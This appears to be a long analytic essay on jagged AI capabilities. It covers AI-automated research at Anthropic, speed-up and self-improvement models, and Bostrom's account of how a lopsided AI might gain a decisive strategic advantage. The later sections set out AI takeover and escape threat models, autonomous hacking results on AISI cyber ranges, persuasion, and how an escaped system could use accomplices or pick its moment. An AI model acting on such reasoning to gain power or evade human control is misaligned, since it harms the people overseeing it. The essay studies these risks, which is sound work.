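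METR's tasks have no opponents, which is their most serious omission for predicting a contest with people. Witkin, in *Against the METR graph*, quotes a list from METR's original paper of ways in which its tasks differ from real work. None of the tasks involved other autonomous agents, few required careful use of a limited resource, and very few punished mistakes. A model that can complete a week of programming is still more useful to its owner, and potentially more dangerous, than one that can manage only four minutes, so Witkin goes too far in concluding that the benchmark is almost no evidence about whether AI will replace workers or threaten humanity. But people who wanted to stop such a model would interfere with its work, compete with it for resources and try to exploit its mistakes, and METR measured its horizon almost entirely without these pressures.

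## AI research done partly by AI

AI companies now use their models to help build the next ones. Models do some parts of this work far faster than people and other parts badly, so the work shows how much a system can achieve with a few great strengths despite serious weaknesses. It is also relevant to I. J. Good's prediction of an intelligence explosion.

### What Anthropic reports about its own work

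Anthropic has published several self-reported measures of how much of its research and engineering its Claude models do. Most come from Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, but the figure for work "led" by Claude comes from a September 2026 post on the pace of AI development.

| Measure | Before | In 2026 | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Merged code written by Claude | Low single digits (early 2025) | Over 80% (May) | Lines added to the company's codebase |
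| Code merged per engineer per day | 2024 level | 8 times as much (second quarter) | Number of lines |
| Speed-up of a small training program | About 3-fold (May 2025) | About 52-fold (April) | Average on a fixed test |
| Output with Claude, compared with no AI | | 4 times as much (March) | Median estimate of 130 research staff |
| Research work "led" by Claude | Under 1% (February) | 26% (August) | Ratings by Anthropic's own models |

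The 80% is a share of lines of code, which is a poor measure of how much time Claude saves. Redwood Research's *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?* points out that nobody knows how to convert the share of code that AI writes into a speed-up for engineers. The share also depends on what counts as code. Estimates of 90% or more from Anthropic's leaders include scripts and experimental code that never reach the main codebase. Anthropic says the eightfold rise in lines per engineer almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity.

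The 52-fold figure is from a test that Anthropic repeats with every new model. Claude gets a program that trains a small AI model and has to make the program run as fast as possible while still passing the same checks. A skilled researcher needs four to eight hours to make it four times as fast. Claude's speed-up is much larger, but this compares it with only one working day of human effort, and Anthropic gives no figure for the best human with several weeks to work on it. Anthropic also warns that the speed-up depends on how inefficient the original program was, so real training runs would not become 52 times faster.

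Work that Claude "leads" still has human supervision, so 26% is not a share of research that runs without people.

### The pace of the whole

None of these measures shows how much AI is speeding up improvements in Anthropic's models. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, which came out in September, states that the company's internal measures do not show that AI has caused a sustained doubling of the pace of development. It also states that Opus 5.5 remains "far from substituting" for the company's research scientists and engineers. Anthropic reached a similar conclusion about Claude Opus 5 in July.

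These statements are also self-reported, and Anthropic could benefit from either high or low estimates. Impressive figures on automation help to sell Claude, while a finding of dramatic acceleration would cross a threshold in the company's own safety policy. METR (2026) did some outside checking, spending ten business days testing Opus 5.5. It tried to assess whether AI had already dramatically accelerated Anthropic's research, or would do so once staff used the new model. Anthropic reports that external testing agreed with its own conclusion. METR was not paid, but Anthropic could review and edit the published summary before METR approved the final text.

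One company's model writes most of the company's code, and its researchers believe they produce four times as much with it, but the company is still not progressing twice as fast. These facts conflict less than they seem to.

### Why a 52-fold speed-up can shrink to less than five

Suppose a share *f* of the time a project takes becomes *s* times faster and the rest takes as long as before. The whole project then becomes faster by a factor of

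1 / ((1 − *f*) + *f*/*s*).

Computer scientists call this Amdahl's law. If *f* is 0.8 and *s* is 52, the result is 1 / (0.2 + 0.8/52), or about 4.6. The value of *f* here is invented. The 80% figure for merged code can't be used for *f*, because it measures a share of code and *f* is a share of time.

| Share of time sped up | 4 times faster | 52 times faster | Instant |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.6 | 2.0 | 2 |
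| 80% | 2.5 | 4.6 | 5 |
| 95% | 3.5 | 14.6 | 20 |

When a model can do the work that takes up 80% of a project's time, the project would become only five times faster even if the model did that work instantly. Raising that share to 95% would more than triple the project's overall speed-up, whereas increasing the model's speed-up on its own part from 52-fold to infinite would add very little.

The formula also shows how Anthropic's staff could be roughly right about a fourfold gain while overall progress less than doubled. A fourfold speed-up doubles the pace only if it applies to at least two-thirds of research time. Much of AI research consists of waiting for experiments to run on scarce chips, and a faster programmer does not shorten that wait. The staff may also have overestimated the gain. Anthropic expects the true gain was somewhat lower than fourfold, and METR has found that developers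 can overestimate how much AI speeds them up.

Outside the AI companies, too, AI has increased coding more than it has increased finished software. Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180% but releases by only 30%, with no corresponding rise in downloads (described in MIT Sloan, *AI boosts worker productivity*, 2026). If coding became 2.8 times faster and releases 1.3 times more frequent, the formula implies that coding had taken up about 36% of the time needed for a release. That is believable, but 180% is the top of a range, and some of the extra activity may have been code that nobody needed.

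### When the limit moves

Once a model speeds up the slowest step of a project, another step becomes the slowest. The hours below are invented and describe a project that originally took 100 hours.

| Change | Coding | Review | Experiments | Choosing what to do | Total | Overall speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 60 | 20 | 15 | 5 | 100 | 1 |
| Coding 50 times faster | 1.2 | 20 | 15 | 5 | 41.2 | 2.4 |
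| Review 10 times faster as well | 1.2 | 2 | 15 | 5 | 23.2 | 4.3 |
| Experiments 5 times faster as well | 1.2 | 2 | 3 | 5 | 11.2 | 8.9 |

After the first change, review takes up nearly half the remaining time. Making review ten times faster would have sped up the original project by only 22%, but now it speeds up the remaining work by 78%. After the second change, experiments are the bottleneck, and a better coding model would barely help, since even instant coding would save only another 1.2 hours. By the end, choosing what to do has grown from a twentieth of the project's time to almost half, because the other steps have become faster.

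Anthropic has gone through the first of these changes. When Claude began to produce far more code, human review became a bottleneck, so Anthropic introduced an automated Claude reviewer that reads every proposed change. The company tested such a reviewer on past failures of its claude.ai website and found that it would have caught about a third of the underlying bugs before they reached users. Staff also now have many more ideas, tools and simulations than the company can pursue.

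### Two complete studies that failed

Amdahl's law is about time and assumes that every step is done well enough. In research, a badly done step can make the rest worthless. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) tested whether AI agents could do all the steps. Agents running Claude Opus 4.8 tried to answer the main questions of two papers that had been submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, but not yet published. The researchers who wrote those papers then reviewed what the agents wrote.

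One question was about the personas language models can take on and how well people can control them. The other was how to detect when a model for tabular data receives data unlike its training data. For each question, the agents had six days, $3,000 in credit for using the model, separate credit for GPUs and full web access.

The agents did all the engineering. They searched the literature, repaired crashing machines, ran hundreds of experiments and produced finished documents. People had to fix one fault in the agents' software, and later gave the agents an extra day and asked for more readable writing. The engineering went better than expected. Nine of the 11 collaborators who made predictions about it had thought the agents would get stuck in errors they couldn't resolve.

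The papers were still clear rejections, with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents had started with ideas much like those in the original papers but dropped them after small, weak experiments. In the persona study, the agent had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. In the other study, the agent tried several signals without success and concluded that no useful signal existed, which the reviewer called "a huge leap". Both agents left more than half of their model credit unspent.

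The agents could send drafts to AI reviewers, which raised many of the same objections as the human experts. The agents' own reviewer never accepted a draft. The agents responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims, much as Fable 5.2 added analyses to Mollick's paper on entrepreneurship, but they never changed their approach. It isn't certain that the AI reviewers can recognise good research, because both papers were bad and a reviewer that rejected everything would have looked just as accurate.

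Two papers are a small sample, and the reviewers knew that AI had written them and had preferred answers of their own to the questions. Kirgis and colleagues repeated one study using GPT-5.6 Sol with OpenAI's own agent software, and the model failed in much the same ways. Stronger models have come out since, but in *Where's the 'intelligence explosion'?* (2026), Ramez Naam interprets OpenAI's results on its real research tasks as flat, even while other measures of AI were rising quickly. This is only one commentator's interpretation, but it fits the same pattern.

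### Steps that multiply

Economists have a model for work in which one bad step spoils the rest. Michael Kremer proposed it in *The O-Ring Theory of Economic Development* (1993) and named it after the rubber seal whose failure destroyed the space shuttle Challenger in 1986. If a product needs *n* steps and step *i* has quality *q*ᵢ between 0 and 1, its value is proportional to

*q*₁ × *q*₂ × … × *q*ₙ.

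If a research project has four steps of quality 0.99 and a fifth, choosing the approach, of quality 0.2, the product of the five is about 0.19. Making the four good steps perfect raises it only to 0.20, while raising the weak one to 0.4 doubles it to 0.38. The rejected papers look like this, with nearly perfect engineering but poor judgement about what would answer the question.

Both models are mathematically related to the averages used to score AI systems. Under Amdahl's law, the overall speed is a weighted harmonic mean of the speeds of the steps. The O-ring product ranks projects in the same order as a geometric mean with equal weights.

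Charles Jones, an economist at Stanford, applies the idea of weak links to whole economies in *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (2026). Even very large gains in the tasks AI can do may raise total output only slowly, because the tasks it can't yet do hold back the rest. The same reasoning applies within a laboratory.

Weak links can also make the people who handle them more productive. In *O-Ring Automation* (2026), Joshua Gans and Avi Goldfarb model a worker who divides a fixed amount of time among several tasks. When a machine takes over one task, the worker has more time for the others and does them better.

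For example, suppose someone has ten hours for two tasks, the quality of each task is the number of hours spent on it divided by ten, and the quality of the result is the product of the two. Five hours on each gives 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. If a machine does one task at a quality of 0.5, the person can spend all ten hours on the other, and the result is 0.5 × 1 = 0.5. The result is twice as good, even though the machine does its task no better than the person did in five hours. A machine with a quality of 0.3 would still be worth using, but one with a quality of 0.2 would not, because the person can achieve 0.25 alone.

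### Working around the weak steps

A system's weaknesses may matter much less when people cover them. Anthropic argues that even if Claude never develops good research judgement, people can spend most of their time choosing a direction, which is a small share of the work, while Claude does the rest. Each researcher could then steer much more work. The argument seems right, but it describes a team of people and AI. A system that depends on people for judgement can't be called superhuman at research by itself, and those people still limit what the team can do.

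Companies can also reorganise work so that a step AI does well replaces one it does badly. Suppose only one idea in ten is good, and a model can't tell which. If it can test each idea in a fiftieth of the time a person would need, it can try all ten in a fifth of the time a person needs to test one, so its poor judgement matters little. This works only if the tests reliably identify the good idea and don't use too much computing power.

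An Anthropic project on supervising AI met the first condition. Agents had to find ways for a weaker model to train a stronger one. Their score was the share of the gap they closed between the weak model's performance and the strong model's performance when trained on correct answers. The agents in the rejected studies had no such score to improve. Two human researchers closed about 23% of the gap in a week. The agents closed 97% in 800 hours of combined working time, which cost about $18,000. People had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules, and the result did not transfer cleanly to full-size models.

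How much this limits AI research depends on how much of the research has a clear score. Anthropic argues that great new ideas arrive years apart and most progress comes from scaling something up, seeing what breaks and fixing it. Kirgis and colleagues say they don't know how much of the work at leading companies is open-ended, so the two failures they report can't settle the question.

A speed-up can also look larger than it is when AI does work that people would not otherwise have done. In April 2026, Claude made more than 800 fixes that cut one type of error by a factor of a thousand. The engineer in charge estimated that the fixes would have taken a person four years. They were useful, but no one would have spent four years on them, so they did not bring the next model four years closer.

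A more basic objection is that the gap between AI and human judgement may close, as other gaps have. Anthropic looked at 129 moments when a researcher working with Claude had taken an unproductive direction. It showed various models the work up to that point and asked what they would do next. Another Claude model, which could see how the session had ended, judged whether the model's choice was better than the researcher's. It rated Claude Opus 4.5's choice better in 51% of cases, and that of Claude Mythos Preview, a model from April 2026, in 64%.

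These were moments when the researcher was known to have chosen badly. At 127 other moments, when the researcher had chosen a strong next step, the models' suggestions were better only about 20% of the time. The rise from 51% to 64% is some evidence that the models' judgement is improving, but it doesn't show that a model would do better than a researcher over a whole project.

### How strong the feedback has to be

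If AI research can remove AI's weaknesses, the limits described so far might be temporary, and progress might speed up by itself. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) work out how strong this feedback would have to be for AI progress to keep accelerating even if the number of researchers and the amount of computing power stopped growing. They call this a self-sustaining acceleration. Fully automating research would not guarantee one, because new ideas may get harder to find faster than AI gets better at finding them.

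In their model, better AI increases research effort, more research effort produces more efficient algorithms, and more efficient algorithms produce better AI. The acceleration sustains itself if

*r* × *e* × *c* > 1.

Here *r* is how much algorithms improve in response to research effort. Cunningham and colleagues estimate it at 1, because algorithmic efficiency and research effort have both roughly tripled each year. They measure AI's ability by the Epoch Capabilities Index. They put *c* at about 6.5, which means that doubling algorithmic efficiency adds about 4.5 points to the index. The factor *e* is the proportional increase in research effort from each additional point on the index. For the product of the three factors to exceed 1, *e* has to be more than 1/6.5, or about 15%.

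Claude Opus 4.8 scored one point higher than Claude Opus 4.7. Anthropic would therefore have met the condition if switching from Opus 4.7 to Opus 4.8 had made its research 15% more productive.

There is hardly any direct evidence on *e*, so Cunningham and colleagues make a rough estimate. Opus 4.8 is 16 points above Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025, when studies had not clearly shown that AI made engineers faster. If AI now makes them four times as productive, as Anthropic's staff estimated, each point multiplies productivity by the 16th root of 4, a gain of about 9%. That is below the threshold, even though the fourfold estimate is probably too high. A twofold gain would work out to only about 4% per point.

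Feedback below the threshold still amplifies progress from other sources. At 9%, one extra point on the index eventually leads to a little over half a point more, which leads to about another third of a point, and so on. In this simplified picture, adding enough computing power to gain one point would eventually raise the index by about 2.3 points in total.

The conclusion depends heavily on uncertain inputs. Cunningham and colleagues also cite an estimate that algorithmic efficiency grows tenfold a year rather than threefold. Changing only that figure would make *r* about 2.1 and lower the threshold to around 7%, below the rough estimate of 9%. The 9% is also an average over 16 points. If the whole fourfold gain had come with the last eight, the gain over those eight would be 19% per point. But engineers' productivity is only one part of research effort, which also includes computing power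 for experiments. Cunningham and colleagues believe that the feedback was below the threshold over this period but is getting stronger, and they don't rule out a self-sustaining acceleration in the near future.

*e* has probably risen since the estimate. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing power used for internal coding by AI had grown 100-fold in six months. This shows that the company relies much more on AI for research, but not how much more research it gets done.

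### Spurts and bottlenecks

Even feedback above the threshold might not last. Suppose training a model requires two processes and AI can improve only one of them. If their efficiencies are *A*₁ and *A*₂ and their costs add up, the overall efficiency *A* is given by

1/*A* = 1/*A*₁ + 1/*A*₂.

If AI can improve only one of two equally costly processes, making that process infinitely efficient only doubles overall efficiency. Cunningham and colleagues call this temporary acceleration a growth spurt. It ends when the process that AI can't improve accounts for nearly all the cost, and it can resume if AI learns to improve that process too. A spurt can also end at a natural ceiling. For example, a program that already uses half of a chip's capacity can become at most twice as efficient.

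Computing power may be another limit, because some better algorithms only help at a larger scale. In an extreme version, ability equals *T* times the smaller of *A* and *T*, where *T* is the computing power used for training. With *T* at 10, raising *A* from 5 to 10 doubles ability from 50 to 100, but raising it from 10 to 1,000 adds nothing until the company gets more chips. Recursive feedback can also weaken in other ways. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) models a delay before an improvement makes research more productive, and the loss of part of the potential gain during development.

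Acceleration can also sustain itself if a model improves only at the abilities that improve algorithms. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish these narrow abilities, which help with AI research, from broad ones, which matter to the rest of the economy. They think narrow acceleration is more likely in the near term, mostly in work that a computer can check, such as programming and mathematics. Progress in messier areas could remain slow, for instance because data is scarce, and the system's abilities would then become more jagged as it improved.

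But progress in one narrow area may also lead to progress in others. A system aimed only at doing well on benchmarks might discover an algorithm that learns from very few examples and keeps learning while people use it. Such an algorithm could help close capability gaps unrelated to AI research.

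## Strategic advantage for a system with weak points

A system that helps build its successors might lose its weaknesses over time. Whether it could gain serious power before then depends on which weaknesses it has and who opposes it. Bostrom discusses this in the "Cognitive superpowers" chapter of *Superintelligence* (2014), where he asks how a system that starts as software could take control of the world.

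Nick Bostrom sees little use in a single score for judging what an AI could do. If we learned that a future AI had an IQ of 6,455, he writes, we would have no idea what it could do. It might answer IQ-test questions extremely efficiently yet lack the general intelligence of a normal adult. He therefore lists six tasks that matter for gaining power and considers systems that have the skills for some or all of them.

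### Six abilities that matter for power

| Ability | What it involves | What it could bring |
|---|---|---|
| Intelligence amplification | AI programming and research on improving minds | A more intelligent system |
| Strategizing | Planning, forecasting and setting priorities | Distant goals, and success against intelligent opponents |
| Social manipulation | Understanding and persuading people | Human helpers, and influence over states and organisations |
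| Hacking | Finding and exploiting security flaws | Computing power, money and control of infrastructure |
| Technology research | Designing advanced technologies | Military force and surveillance |
| Economic productivity | Skilled intellectual work | Wealth to buy influence, services and hardware |

Bostrom says that a system has a "superpower" if it is good enough at one of these. Katja Grace's *Superintelligence 8* (2014), a set of reading-group notes on the chapter, explains that the system's ability has to substantially exceed the combined ability of the rest of civilisation. A system that was better than any individual hacker wouldn't qualify if the world's security teams could stop it by working together. Having a superpower is much closer to being superhuman in effect than to being superhuman at a task.

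### How one ability could supply the others

A system that becomes better than people at designing AI can use that skill to improve itself, which also makes it better at designing AI. It can then build whatever abilities it still lacks. Bostrom says these abilities are within the system's "indirect reach". He allows that an early system might vaguely resemble a stereotypical nerd, good at mathematics and programming and bad with people, but argues that it would not have to stay that way.

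Other abilities might work as starting points. A superhuman strategist could arrange to become the system that human researchers most wanted to improve. A comment on *Superintelligence 8* suggests that a very persuasive system could get AI researchers to help it, and that one good at hacking or business could raise the money to pay them.

This argument assumes that the system can use its strengths to develop the abilities it lacks without needing those abilities to do so. A jagged profile casts doubt on that assumption. The AI agents that wrote two rejected research papers did nearly all the engineering well but gave up on good ideas after small, weak experiments. If better research judgement is hard to design without good research judgement, a system like that could fail to develop it.

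Bostrom is unsure whether a system could have some of the six superpowers and remain unable to acquire the rest for a significant time, though summaries of his argument suggest he is more certain. He suspects that creating any one of them requires solving the whole problem of human-level AI, in which case a badly lopsided system would never gain a superpower. But he can also imagine an engineering AI that is brilliant at inventing technology and has no other skills. He objects that, to be useful, such a system might have to interpret requests, predict how a design would behave in the real world, deal with unexpected faults and obtain materials.

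The argument also depends on whether the system has opponents. Bostrom argues that if no other agents compete with the system, its starting abilities hardly matter above some minimum, because it has time to plan a safe way to gain the others. Grace notes that this minimum appears to be low, and that human intelligence already meets it. If the system does have opponents, its abilities matter relative to theirs, and they can exploit its weaknesses for as long as they remain.

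Some critics reject an earlier step in the argument. *Critique of Superintelligence Part 1* describes Bostrom's treatment of the nature of intelligence as the biggest problem with his book *Superintelligence*. The computer scientist Ernest Davis, whom Grace quotes, doubts that a large gain in intelligence must bring an equally large gain in power. Bostrom compares the gap between a superintelligence and people to the gap between people and much simpler animals. Davis asks what would follow if it were more like the gap between an elephant and a mouse, since elephants have far larger brains than mice but don't rule over them.

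### A simulated attack on a company network

Hacking is among the most clearly measured of the six abilities. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, built The Last Ones, a simulated 32-step attack on a company network. The institute estimates that people would need about 20 hours to complete it.

In April 2026, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to finish the simulation, in 3 of 10 attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6. In May, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported that a newer version of Mythos Preview finished in 6 of 10 attempts.

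| Simulated network | Reported | Model | Solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Last Ones | April 2026 | Claude Mythos Preview | 3 of 10 |
| The Last Ones | May 2026 | Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | 6 of 10 |
| The Last Ones | May 2026 | GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 |
| Cooling Tower | April 2026 | Claude Mythos Preview | None |
| Cooling Tower | May 2026 | Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | 3 of 10 |
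| Zero Energy | December 2026 | GPT-5.6 Sol | None |
| Zero Energy | December 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | Every completed run |
| Zero Energy | December 2026 | GPT-6.2 Astra | Every completed run |

With only ten attempts each, the rise from three to six could be due to chance. The result on Cooling Tower, which the older version had never completed, makes a real improvement more likely. Cooling Tower simulates a site with industrial control equipment, but AISI found that the older version got stuck on the ordinary office computers. Someone who knew only that it had failed the test might have wrongly attributed the failure to the industrial equipment.

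The first two networks were small and undefended, with nobody watching for intruders. The model started with access to them, and AISI did not penalise actions that would have set off security alerts. AISI therefore could not say whether Mythos Preview could attack a well-defended system.

A model that succeeds on 30% of attempts and can keep trying without penalty will almost certainly succeed eventually. If half of its failures lead the defenders to shut it out for good, its chance of ever succeeding falls to 0.3 / (1 − 0.7 × 0.5), or about 46%. If every failure does, the chance is 30%.

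The scores also don't show that Mythos Preview was superhuman at this task. The 20 hours are an estimate of how long people would take, and the test did not include a group of human experts to provide a baseline completion rate.

### What the completion rates imply about each step

If the 32 steps were equally hard and independent, and one failure ended the attempt, a model with a success rate of *p* per step would finish with probability *p*³². A completion rate of 30% then implies

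*p* = 0.3^(1/32) ≈ 0.963,

or 96.3% per step, and a completion rate of 60% implies 98.4%. The chance of failing at any one step only has to fall from 3.7% to 1.6% for the completion rate to double. On long tasks like this, a small gain in reliability can look like a sudden jump in ability.

Steps are rarely equally hard. Suppose a model attempts a 32-step task and succeeds 99% of the time on each of the first 31 steps but only 50% of the time on the last. It finishes with probability 0.99³¹ × 0.5, or about 37%. A model that succeeded 96.9% of the time on every step would finish about as often, so the completion rate alone doesn't show whether a model has one weak step or is slightly unreliable on all of them.

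The two models would need different improvements. For the one with the weak step, making the other 31 steps perfect would raise the completion rate only to 50%, while raising the weak step to 99% would bring it to about 72%. Defenders who knew about the weak step could make that step harder. Cutting the model's chance of success there from 50% to 25% would halve its completion rate, however good it was at the other steps.

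The average of 22 steps gives a hint about which description fits Mythos Preview better. If every step had a 96.3% chance of success, the failed attempts should have ended after about 12 steps on average. Three complete attempts account for 96 of the 220 steps, which leaves 124 for the seven failed attempts, or close to 18 each. Failing later than expected suggests that some later steps were harder than the rest. This is only suggestive, since it depends on seven failed attempts and on the steps following one another in strict order.

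### A harder network, eight months later

On 1 December 2026, AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reported results from a network with stronger security controls. Unlike The Last Ones, it had no route that its designers had deliberately left open. GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solved it without human help in every completed run, while GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. According to The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026), AISI had spent five months building the network, and the models solved it the first time it was used.

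The test was still easier than a real attack in some respects. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that it used automated protection but had no security team, human or AI, to respond to the intrusion. A configuration mistake gave the models a better starting position than the designers intended, the goal was narrow, and the models' safeguards were switched off. But the test may also understate what the models can do, since a larger budget, better software around the model or a human guide could improve the results.

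In a statement quoted in Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*, Peter Haigh of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre said the results neither proved that AI could reliably break into any hardened organisation nor gave evidence that a model could evade a capable security team. But he also pointed out that the simulated network might be more secure than many real ones.

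A typical run by GPT-6.2 Astra took 15.4 hours and cost $168, according to Help Net Security. At that price an attacker could afford many attempts, but a defender could afford to run the same search first. *Cybersecurity Looks Like Proof of Work Now* (Willison, 2026) repeats Drew Breunig's argument that defenders have to spend more on finding flaws than attackers will spend on exploiting them. That favours rich defenders with one system to protect, and is much worse for a hospital or small town that can't match what an attacker will spend.

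Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped?* mentions the sceptics' point that GPT-5.5 matches Mythos Preview on a range of hacking benchmarks, yet GPT-5.5's release did not lead to a catastrophe. This is a good reason not to predict disasters directly from test scores like these. However, companies release models with safeguards, and a few months without a catastrophe are little evidence of what a determined attacker could do without those safeguards. By December, AI-assisted attacks had targeted several governments and public bodies, according to The Jakarta Post.

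### Persuasion and business

Persuasion may be a second great strength. In a June 2026 preprint, *AI systems out-persuade expert humans*, Hackenburg and colleagues found that AI systems were more persuasive than debate champions and nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations.

This is better evidence of a superhuman ability than the hacking tests provide, because the comparison is with skilled people doing the same thing. But social manipulation in Bostrom's sense requires much more than winning a debate or getting a donation. It includes persuading a guard to release a confined AI, or a state to change its policy. The people involved would have good reasons to be suspicious, and they could take their time and ask others for advice.

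Claude Fable 5.2 did poorly at running Vending-Bench's simulated business, where it treated ordinary complaints as possible traps. That mistake is relevant to strategizing as well as economic productivity. Strategizing on Bostrom's list includes overcoming intelligent opposition, and a system that can't tell an unhappy customer from an enemy would have trouble deciding whom to trust in a conflict.

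Physical work isn't on the list, but a system would need it done to build factories or weapons. Tesla's driving software has improved far more slowly than models' skills in software and mathematics. If that difference is typical, AI systems will still need people for physical work after they no longer need them to write code.

### Dependence on people

Morris and colleagues describe one way jaggedness could make AI safer. A highly jagged system may be a specialist that can't carry out a complex plan across several fields by itself, so it would still depend on people for the parts it can't do. Those people would probably also supervise it more closely. Such a system arguably poses less risk of escaping human control than an evenly capable one, though the researchers say this needs testing.

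Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, are also sceptical that capable systems will take control, but for a different reason. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they separate capability from power, the ability to change one's environment. An extremely capable system has little power if nobody gives it access to money, networks or authority. They think it is more important to keep AI systems from acquiring power, and doing so does not require knowing every strength and weakness in advance. They also predict that AI won't be much better than trained people at persuading others to act against their own interests. The donation study doesn't settle whether that prediction is right, because someone who gives to a good cause may be glad to have done it.

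Both arguments assume that people can limit how far the system gets because it can't act without them. Their control is strongest when the system needs the ability it lacks, and when the people who supply that ability understand what they are helping with and are willing to refuse. These conditions are hard to meet. Many of the consultants at BCG accepted GPT-4's wrong choice of brand, although checking it was their job. People who fill a system's gaps don't automatically notice errors in the rest of its work, and a very persuasive system might talk them out of their doubts.

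A system that depends on people may also end up working with people who want to cause harm. Morris and colleagues give the example of a model that is very good at attacking computers and easy to jailbreak, or trick into ignoring its safeguards. This weak point makes the model's strength more dangerous, because anyone who knows the trick can use the model to attack computers. They also describe the "Golem Problem", in which a system has superhuman ability in a narrow field but too little common sense to operate safely. It might pursue a goal exactly as stated without anticipating the damage. Jaggedness could therefore make an AI less likely to seize power alone but more likely to cause an accident or serve a criminal.

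### A few strengths above a moderate floor

Someone who worries about jagged systems can accept that they need some general ability to be dangerous, but argue that the level required isn't very high. Morris and colleagues discuss this using an earlier AGI scale, on which an "Emerging" system is about as good as an unskilled person or somewhat better, and a "Competent" one at least matches the median skilled adult. They expect systems with an Emerging capability floor to have little effect on society, even if they have substantial strengths, because a larger effect probably requires some minimum of memory or planning. They think that with a Competent floor, the right combination of strengths might bring changes and risks that people had expected only from more advanced systems.

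They also consider improvement in a model's weakest skills a warning sign in itself. Planning a complicated attack takes reasoning, coding and subject knowledge together, so a model may become more dangerous as its weaker skills catch up, even if its best skill doesn't improve. The increase from three to six completions on The Last Ones could have happened this way, through fewer mistakes at ordinary steps.

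Bostrom retells a scenario by the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky in which only technology research has to be superhuman. The other steps, such as finding someone on the internet who will follow simple instructions for money, require no more than human intelligence. Human-level ability at these steps may not be enough, because steps that a person could do can still go wrong. If a plan had 20 of them and the system had an independent 95% chance of succeeding at each, the whole plan would work only about 36% of the time. A failed step might also alert someone to the plan.

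Human history provides a possible precedent. A comment on *Superintelligence 8* questions whether general intelligence made humans dominant and suggests that the decisive improvement was in storing and passing on information. If so, one fairly narrow advantage was enough for humans to dominate stronger and faster animals, although those animals could not work out what the advantage was and try to block it.

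People can stop a system from using its strengths, though this is easier in some areas than in others. In one discussion, a participant imagined a trading AI that acquired a large share of the world's wealth. Another replied that the world would close its stock markets before that happened, and anyone who wanted to buy shares would have to turn up in person and sign on paper. The AI's superhuman trading skill would then be of little use, because nobody would trade with it electronically.

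Hacking gives the attacker more choice of targets. Suppose a system could break into just 1% of well-defended organisations. Among a thousand of them, it could get into about ten, which would be enough if any of them served its purpose. Defenders can't close every network as they might close a stock market, because too much of daily life depends on them, but they can take smaller steps. Infosecurity Magazine reports that Haigh advises cutting off internet access for systems that don't need it and being ready to isolate any that an attacker has entered.

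### Ways around a gap

A system may not have to improve a weak ability if it can get the result in another way. Bostrom writes that the power of a superintelligence "resides in its brain, not its hands", and that a single willing accomplice would probably be enough to do its physical work until it could build machines of its own. A system can also use ordinary software, ask a different model or choose a plan that doesn't need the ability.

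There is good evidence that this works for some gaps. GPT-6 Astra did far better on ARC-AGI-3 with a harness that managed its memory differently. When Fable 5.2's world-building project stalled because of its own rules, a separate team of agents got it moving again. However, OpenAI's engineers built the features used in the first solution, and Mollick had to ask for the second. A system acting against people's wishes would have to notice the problem itself.

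Handing over tasks may be the hardest part of working around a weak point. The system has to recognise that it is bad at the task, explain what it wants and judge the result. Arithmetic easily meets all three conditions, since calculators are cheap and reliable. Recognising deception is much harder to hand over. A system that can't tell when someone is lying could hire an adviser, but it would then have to decide whether the adviser was honest. Using more copies of the same model doesn't help much either, because the copies are likely to make the same mistake with the same confidence.

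Each outside helper a system uses to fill a gap in its abilities also gives its opponents another way to interfere. Someone the system hires could report it to the police or already be working for its opponents, and a supplier could sell it faulty equipment. An ability the system has itself is harder for opponents to interfere with.

Having a copy of the language model would give its developer another advantage in such a conflict. Wang and colleagues beat KataGo by training against a frozen copy for as long as they needed. A developer whose model had escaped could look for blind spots in the same way, on its own computers and without alerting the escaped version. This might fail if the system kept learning after it escaped, or if it acted faster than anyone could search. A general system also may not have blind spots as consistent and damaging as the ring in Go.

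A plan that avoids the weak point altogether is harder to counter, but larger goals allow a plan to leave out fewer abilities. An attacker who only wants to steal money may never need physical work or months of sound management. Domination would need both, because whoever was in control would have to keep power stations, factories and data centres running while people tried to stop them.

### Damage and domination

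Causing serious harm and gaining a decisive strategic advantage require very different levels of reliability, and much of the disagreement about jagged systems comes from treating them as two points on one scale. Suppose a system has the same chance of success against each of ten separate targets.

| Chance of success per target | At least one success in ten | Success against all ten |
|---|---|---|
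| 30% | 97% | 0.0006% |
| 60% | 99.99% | 0.6% |
| 90% | Almost 100% | 35% |
| 99% | Almost 100% | 90% |

An attacker who only wants to cause damage may need only one success, so a system that usually fails can still be dangerous. A system that has to defeat every opponent must be nearly perfect against each one. Real targets aren't independent, which can help either side. One flaw in widely used software could let an attacker into all of them at once, while one failed attempt could warn the rest.

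A system that aims only to cause damage can also choose when and where to attack, so it can avoid exposing a weakness for the short time the attack lasts. If it aims to dominate, its opponents eventually get that choice, because it has to protect its weaknesses and everything it controls for years against people who can study its behaviour and wait.

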